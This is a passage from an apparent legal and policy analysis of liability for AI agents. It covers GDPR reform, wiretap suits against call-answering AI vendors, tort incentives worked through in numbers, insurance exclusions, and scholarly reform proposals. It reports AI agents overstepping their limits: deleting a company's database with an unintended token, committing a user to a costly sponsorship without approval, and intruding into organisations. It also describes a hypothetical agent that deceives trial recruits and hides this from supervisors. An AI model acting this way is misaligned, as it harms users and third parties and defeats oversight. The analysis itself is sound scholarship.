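The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package (European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed, and to relax the exception for contracts. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the rewrite. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22.

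An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban and its exceptions but loosened the exception for contracts. At present, a bank whose employees could assess loans may struggle to show that an automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Under the draft, the bank would not have to show that only software could make the decision. The exception would then cover many more companies, because a person could make almost any decision about a contract.

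The April draft also allowed companies to process sensitive data that turned up incidentally while they were developing or operating an AI system, subject to safeguards. That might help an app maker that comes across Maya's illness while looking for a restaurant booking, but not one that offers to summarise medical letters. Another change extended Article 25 to processors, so a company that hosts a model for others would itself have to design its service to protect personal data. At present, that duty falls on its customers.

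The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest and people can object. The right to object would be of little use to Maya, because she doesn't know that the assistant has read her emails.

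Neither Rudl's report nor White's, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions Article 22, so the April draft indicates the governments' thinking but may not be their final text. Negotiations on the final law can begin only once the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the EU adopts a change, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

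### Calls that a vendor could reuse

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and claimants have turned to much older statutes. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, a response to telephone wiretapping, forbids a third party to listen in on a call without the consent of everyone on the line. Businesses now use AI to answer their phones or to help the employees who do, and callers have sued the companies that supply the AI.

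A party to a call cannot eavesdrop on it, so cases about call-answering software depend on whether the vendor counts as a third party. If a shop records a call on its own tape recorder, the recorder's maker hears nothing, but a stranger whom the shop lets listen on another extension is a third party. Software that runs on a vendor's servers resembles the recorder in some ways and the stranger in others.

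Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor counts as an extension of the business that uses it. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge treated a company that recorded visits to a website as an extension of the website's owner because nobody alleged that the company had used the data for itself. Other judges ask whether the vendor is capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it never has.

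*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the second test. The claimants had phoned businesses that used Google's call-centre software, which could transcribe and analyse calls live. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, refused to dismiss the claim. As PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) explains, Google's contract terms reserved rights to use the data, which made it plausible that Google could use the data for itself. The claimants did not have to show that it had done so.

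Another judge reached a similar result later that year in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, which concerned an AI voice assistant that took a customer's order for a pizza restaurant. The vendor's privacy policy suggested that it could use customers' data for its own purposes. Both rulings came before trial and decided only that the claims were plausible. Either vendor could still win, for example by proving that it could not reuse the calls or that callers had consented.

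A vendor that could face a trial over the wording of its privacy policy will probably change it. Deleting each recording after the call, or encrypting it with a key that only the restaurant holds, would be safer still, since the test concerns what the vendor is able to do. PYMNTS reports advice from the law firm Babalakin & Co. that vendors can reduce their risk by acting purely as processors, with technical and contractual limits on their own use of the data. Vendors that do this lose material for improving their products.

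The capability test can be harsh on a vendor that has done nothing with the calls, but it means callers do not have to prove what happened on servers they cannot inspect. European law distinguishes more clearly between being able to reuse calls and actually reusing them, because only a vendor that reuses them becomes a controller. A vendor that does not must still keep the recordings secure.

The amounts at stake are also very different. California's statute lets a claimant recover $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. If a voice assistant unlawfully listened to one call from each of 20,000 Californians, the total would be

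20,000 × $5,000 = $100 million

An EU claimant who proves real distress may get €1,000 or less, and most people whose data an assistant misused would not sue for that.

### Which rules limit what an AI agent can see and do?

The California statute gives vendors a strong financial reason to limit their own use of what people say to an AI agent, but it does little to limit what the agent can do. A pizza restaurant's voice assistant could delete every recording and still have access to the whole customer database and permission to issue refunds.

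Article 22 covers what an AI agent may decide but mostly doesn't limit what the agent can read. A company can usually avoid the article by adding a human reviewer with real influence over the decision. The right to an explanation gives companies a reason to keep logs. Article 22 hardly matters for Elena's assistant, because booking a table or forwarding a letter is rarely the kind of decision it covers.

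Data minimisation and Article 25 fit the problem best because they apply to an AI agent's permissions, so a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. The maximum fine for breaking the minimisation principle is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for breaking Article 25 it is €10 million or 2%. For an app maker with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximums are €80 million and €40 million. However, regulators must keep fines proportionate, and a company may reasonably doubt that anyone will inspect its default settings.

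These duties also fall mainly on controllers. An app maker that has to limit access will look for a model and tools that let it do so, which gives developers a commercial reason to build in such limits. The April draft would add a legal duty for developers that host their models and process other companies' data. It would not cover a developer that releases software that users run on their own computers and never receives their data, even if the software reads the whole inbox by default.

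## Whether the law gives developers reason to build controllable agents

Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for giving an AI agent too much access, even if no one has been harmed. Tort law mostly applies after harm has occurred, by making someone pay for it. In the economic theory of liability, a company that must pay for the harm its products cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But the legal scholar Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a company may skip a safety measure if it expects the claims to cost less than the measure.

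Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that makes payments for businesses. Each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that causes $100 million of harm. A control feature that holds unusual payments until a person approves them would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall by

(5% − 1%) × $100 million = $4 million

The feature is therefore worth $4 million a year to society, twice its $2 million cost. But a developer that expects to pay for only 30% of the harm would save just $1.2 million by including the feature, so it leaves it out. The developer would break even if it expected to pay for 50% of the harm.

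Developers face pressure from the market as well as the courts. If the fault would drive away customers worth $25 million to the developer, the feature saves it another 4% × $25 million = $1 million. The total saving is then $2.2 million, so the developer installs the feature.

### Where the other 70% goes

A developer's share can fall to 30% without any one large gap in the law. Suppose victims sue over half of their losses, win three-quarters of those claims, and persuade courts to put 80% of the blame on the developer:

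0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3

Contract caps can make the share of losses that a developer pays much lower. In the earlier example, the business customers of coding agents could recover at most 0.36% of a $500,000 loss. At that share, reducing harm by $4 million would save the developer only $14,400. The economic loss rule similarly limits what outsiders can recover when they lose only money.

Some victims never sue. Hugging Face chose not to, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. Others sue but cannot prove causation. US courts generally ask whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If a missing feature would have prevented 40% of accidents like the claimant's, the claimant loses, as does everyone else in the same position, and the developer pays nothing for leaving the feature out.

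Punitive damages strengthen the incentive to build the control feature. Tesla's share of the victims' losses in *Benavides* was 33%, which would make the feature worth only $1.32 million to a developer in the same position. With the punitive award, Tesla owes about 188% of those losses, which would make the feature worth $7.5 million. That figure is too high as a forecast, because an earlier jury cleared Tesla and many claims settle. Even so, a developer's calculation could depend heavily on the punitive award, which is the part of the verdict most likely to be reduced on appeal.

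### Harm larger than the company

A developer with $20 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay for $100 million of harm. Even if the law makes it liable for all of that harm, the control feature saves it only 4% × $20 million = $800,000. If the possible harm grows to $1 billion, the saving is still $800,000. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the extreme case of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, the company has no further financial reason to limit the harm.

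One answer is to let victims sue a richer company in the supply chain, as the EU's product liability directive does when the fault lies in the underlying model. Another is to require small developers to buy insurance.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Unlike negligence, strict liability makes even a careful developer pay for harm. Leaving out the payment feature would be careless under Learned Hand's formula, because including it would cost $2 million, less than the $4 million in expected harm from leaving it out. The omission would also probably be the cause of any accident, because the feature would have prevented four in five accidents.

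Negligence can give the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The table assumes that the developer expects to pay 45% of any harm it is liable for.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the feature | Yearly cost with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 45% × $5 million = $2.25 million | $2 million + 45% × $1 million = $2.45 million |
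| Negligence | 45% × $5 million = $2.25 million | $2 million |

This developer installs the feature under negligence and leaves it out under strict liability. But the result depends on a court knowing that the feature exists and what it can do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence only makes developers adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. This difference matters for AI agents because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable ones reliably safe. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

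Negligence law does little about products that remain too dangerous after every sensible precaution. Suppose the payment agent, with the feature, is worth $600,000 a year to the developer and its customers together but still causes an average of $1 million of harm a year. Society would be better off without it. A careful developer could keep selling the agent under negligence, but full strict liability would make it unprofitable.

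Under strict liability, users and victims have less reason to be careful if the developer always pays. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would therefore generally hold developers strictly liable, except when harm results from a deployer's informed choice or when the AI brings large benefits to outsiders.

The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as happened in computer security.

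### What happened in other industries

Economists have tested parts of this theory outside AI. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared US manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At average liability costs, liability raised research intensity by about 15%, but at very high costs it reduced innovation. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were reacting to design defect claims. However, spending more on research does not always make a product safer.

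In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) used data from every US state from 1970 to 1998, a period when some states adopted no-fault laws that limited drivers' liability for accidents. They estimated that the reduced liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. Other studies of no-fault laws have found no such increase, and liability may affect a driver's caution differently from a company's design process.

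Medical implants offer the closest parallel to AI supply chains. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents before and after suppliers' legal risk rose, and found that innovation by implant makers fell substantially while innovation by their suppliers did not change significantly. A model developer that feared liability for every AI agent built on its model might likewise stop serving riskier customers. That could keep badly controlled agents off the market, but also useful ones that nobody else could build.

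### What AI companies changed

Several companies in the disputes described earlier changed their products or practices, though not all of them had been sued.

| Company | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Kept its coding agent's test databases apart from live ones | A widely publicised deletion, apparently no lawsuit |
| Railway | Delayed deletions that software requests, as it already did on its website | A widely publicised deletion, apparently no lawsuit |
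| Tesla | Tightened Autopilot's checks on drivers in a 2023 recall | Lawsuits and a federal safety investigation |
| Character Technologies | Ended open-ended chats for users under 18 | A lawsuit, press reports and questions from regulators |
| Workday | Obtained two outside accreditations | A court order letting more applicants join a lawsuit |

Replit and Railway show that a developer may add a control quickly without a lawsuit. Both sell to programmers, who follow this kind of news and can take their projects elsewhere. Job applicants cannot choose which screening software an employer uses, so a vendor like Workday faces less pressure from the people its product might harm.

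The strongest evidence that a lawsuit influenced a developer comes from Character Technologies, which acted five months after a judge let claims about its app's design proceed. But regulators were also asking questions, and any of these pressures might have been enough to make it act. Tesla's recall came almost two years before the $243 million verdict against the company, so the verdict cannot explain it.

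The absence of a lawsuit doesn't rule out liability as a cause either, since Railway's lawyers may have worried that the next customer would sue. Comparing similar products under different laws would give better evidence. Once the EU's new product liability directive applies, researchers could check whether developers add confirmation steps for European consumers before adding them for Americans, or for businesses that cannot claim under the directive.

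### Insurers start to exclude AI

Liability insurance could weaken a developer's incentive to build controllable agents because the insurer pays the claims, but it need not if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer that covers the payment agent's developer for its 30% share expects to pay 5% × $30 million = $1.5 million a year without the control feature, and $300,000 with it. If the insurer passes on the whole difference, the developer saves $1.2 million a year by installing the feature, the same as it would without insurance. If every developer pays the same premium, installing the feature saves the developer nothing. Even perfect pricing would not raise the developer's share of liability from 30% to 50%.

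Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), this "silent AI" coverage worries insurers because one badly adjusted system can repeat the same error thousands of times, and there is little history of losses to use in setting prices. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, published optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

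The form defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An AI agent based on a language model would probably fit this definition, since it works by writing text and commands. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. If an AI agent wrote a maintenance schedule and a technician skipped a step and caused an accident, the insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether the accident arose out of AI.

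These policies mainly cover physical injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions matter more for an AI agent that runs a building's heating than for one that loses a customer list. Carrier Management (2026) reports that another insurer, Berkley, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would use this wording. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, argued that without exclusions insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all.

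Cyber insurers are instead mostly clarifying that existing cover applies when AI is involved, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Cover is harder to determine when an AI agent causes a loss using access its owner gave it, because there may be no attacker or unauthorised login. The deletion of PocketOS's database was close to this, though the agent had found a token that nobody meant it to use. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an AI agent that works as designed, and for failures of one model that affect many companies at once.

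When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the insured company bears it, which gives a solvent company more reason to buy controllable agents. If the company is small, victims may have nobody who can pay them.

Specialist insurers are trying to sell cover and controls together. AIUC, a San Francisco company, audits AI agents by trying to make them leak data or act dangerously, and Fortune (2025) reports that the price of its insurance depends on how safe the system is. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to paying less to insure a car with airbags. Another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor a company's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A discount based on an audit would directly reward building an approval step into the payment agent. But the discount has to roughly match how much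 the step reduces losses, and insurers still have few claims from which to estimate that.

### Herbosch's repairs to existing law

Herbosch believes that tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes. As with an ordinary product, the developer of an AI agent chooses the training data, design and safeguards, so the developer can usually reduce the risk most cheaply. It can also spread the cost across its customers. The better a user understands the risk, the more responsibility they should bear, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool whose error rate they know.

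One of these changes would borrow from medical malpractice law, where some courts compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose a missing approval step would have prevented 40% of accidents like the one that cost a claimant $100,000. Under the ordinary rule the claimant gets nothing, but this change would award $40,000 for the lost chance. Developers would then have a reason to add features that prevent fewer than half of accidents. Herbosch also considers making the defendant disprove causation, which would encourage developers and deployers to keep detailed logs.

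Another change would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which US law imposes strict liability. The change fits the doctrine awkwardly, because poor training affects every copy of a model, and the manufacturing defect claim against Tesla failed for a similar reason. Herbosch accepts that the old categories suit AI badly and defends the change because of its effect on incentives. But a court would still have to decide how good the training data should have been, which would bring back much of the negligence inquiry that strict liability is meant to avoid.

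The larger problem is that these repairs leave much of the law unchanged. Better rules on causation do not help a customer whose contract caps the claim at $100, and Herbosch acknowledges that product liability does not cover purely financial losses. A business that understands the risk can decide whether a cheap tool is worth it. That reasoning fits PocketOS, which chose its coding agent, but not the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS and had no say in the choice. Herbosch limits the argument to present-day systems and accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary as AI advances.

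### Weil's damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil wants liability to be the main way to govern AI. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm they cause, and would also pay punitive damages for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. Courts can charge for that risk only after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, because an actual catastrophe could destroy the company or even the courts themselves.

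In Weil's example, an AI agent running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

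Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

US courts could not easily make such an award today. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and here they would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but states cannot change the constitutional limit.

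It is also unclear where the 0.2% would come from. The right total would be $200 million if the true chance were 0.02%, and $20 billion if it were 2%. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require an approval step without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 0.02% or 2%, whereas a tenfold error in the jury's estimate changes the award tenfold.

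Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see tort law as a useful supplement to regulation and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI research that benefits the public. To deal with developers who underestimate the danger, Weil would require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers could not release a model unless they found an insurer or raised enough money to cover themselves.

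The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The suggested answer is to base punitive damages largely on how closely the small accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers save the most by preventing small accidents in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely. The strength of that link would be another difficult thing to estimate.

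The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but under Weil's scheme OpenAI would have paid Hugging Face nothing without a lawsuit. The prospect of very large punitive damages might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue. Weil also argues in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that liability does little to fund safety research that every company can copy, may not reach a foreign developer with no local assets, and has little influence on government officials, who respond more to politics than to damages.

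### Giving the software legal duties

In a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of existing laws and imposing legal duties on the agents directly. Such an agent would refuse an illegal task even if its user wanted it done.

Legal duties for AI agents are necessary because the law currently binds only persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI agent to follow the law to telling a cow to follow it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado evaluates the idea, uses the term "legal actorship" for having duties without legal personality, and looks to Spanish law for a precedent.

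However, legislators wrote most laws for people, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) counts this among the main obstacles to making very capable AI agents obey the law. Many offences depend on intent, and nobody has settled what intent means for software. A law against intentional unauthorised access would therefore not have made clear whether the Australian user's AI agent could cancel a stranger's place on a gym's waitlist. The law can also be uncertain for everyone. Two courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping assistant, so an assistant that strictly followed the law might have refused to shop on Amazon in the spring and agreed to in the autumn.

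According to The Regulatory Review, O'Keefe and co-authors reply that AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, and that an agent could ask for help with difficult cases. Asking for help would have been enough in the gym case, because an agent that was unsure whether it could cancel a stranger's booking would have stopped to ask.

Their proposal would affect developers' incentives only if it were backed by liability. A court could treat an AI agent's breach of its duty as evidence of a defective design and make the developer pay. The proposal would then give judges a clearer standard than "reasonable care", but the same caps and problems of proof would still apply to the developer's share of the harm.

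### Tracing fault through the log

Under the remaining proposals, courts would divide responsibility according to the evidence of what happened. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. Heyneman could not pay that amount, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

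Yao would have a court read the log and find the step that caused the harm. The court would ask what goal the user had set, whether a chain of recorded steps led from that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether it took a high-risk action without confirmation. Heyneman set the goal and left the means to the agent, much as a client does with an independent contractor. A client is generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so the developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or an approval step. Heyneman would be more to blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

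Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require four things of developers.

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter.

Of the proposals here, this one would do the most to reward controllability directly. Judges could check whether an approval step existed without understanding the model. But a developer could meet such a standard with constant pop-ups that users approve out of habit, and then blame the users. Herbosch warns against rewarding developers for designs that highlight the deployer's carelessness instead of reducing harm. Yao partly answers this by requiring confirmation only for high-risk actions and not treating one general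 permission as consent to everything that follows. A court would still need to look at how people used the approval screen.

### Does liability reward not looking?

*Operational Agency* uses a developer's records to show what the developer could have foreseen. If a system's logs contain warnings about a risk, the developer cannot plausibly call the harm unforeseeable. The article compares this to earlier product cases, including one where a court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about a dangerous fuel system. A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that a developer should keep fewer records.

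The payment agent example shows when following that advice would save the developer money. Suppose negligence applies and the developer does not know about the fault, which a $300,000 test would reveal. If the developer never tests, victims can prove little, and it expects to pay for 20% of the harm. If it tests, finds the fault and does nothing, the results come out in court and it pays for 80%. The last column shows what changes if courts hold the failure to test against the developer, raising its expected share from 20% to 60%.

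| Developer's choice | Yearly cost if a missing test protects it | Yearly cost if a missing test counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 20% × $5 million = $1 million | 60% × $5 million = $3 million |
| Tests and installs the feature | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Tests and does nothing | $4.3 million | $4.3 million |

Not testing for the fault is cheapest in the middle column, while testing and fixing it is cheapest in the last. Testing and fixing becomes worthwhile once the share for an untested product exceeds 46%.

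Yao would get a result like the last column by letting courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled a missing or selective log, or make that party disprove fault. The EU's product liability directive already has a similar rule for companies that withhold evidence. *Operational Agency* suggests instead holding a developer responsible for knowing about risks described in its model's training data. That goes too far for a model trained on much of the internet, because almost every risk anyone has written about would count as known.

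Rules about missing evidence work best when a court can tell what evidence should have existed. It is well known in the industry that an AI agent's tool use can be logged, so a missing log looks suspicious. But a court would not notice the absence of a test that nobody has invented, and a developer that never tries to invent it does not look careless. Strict liability would still make that developer pay for the harm if victims could trace it to the developer's product and the developer had the money.
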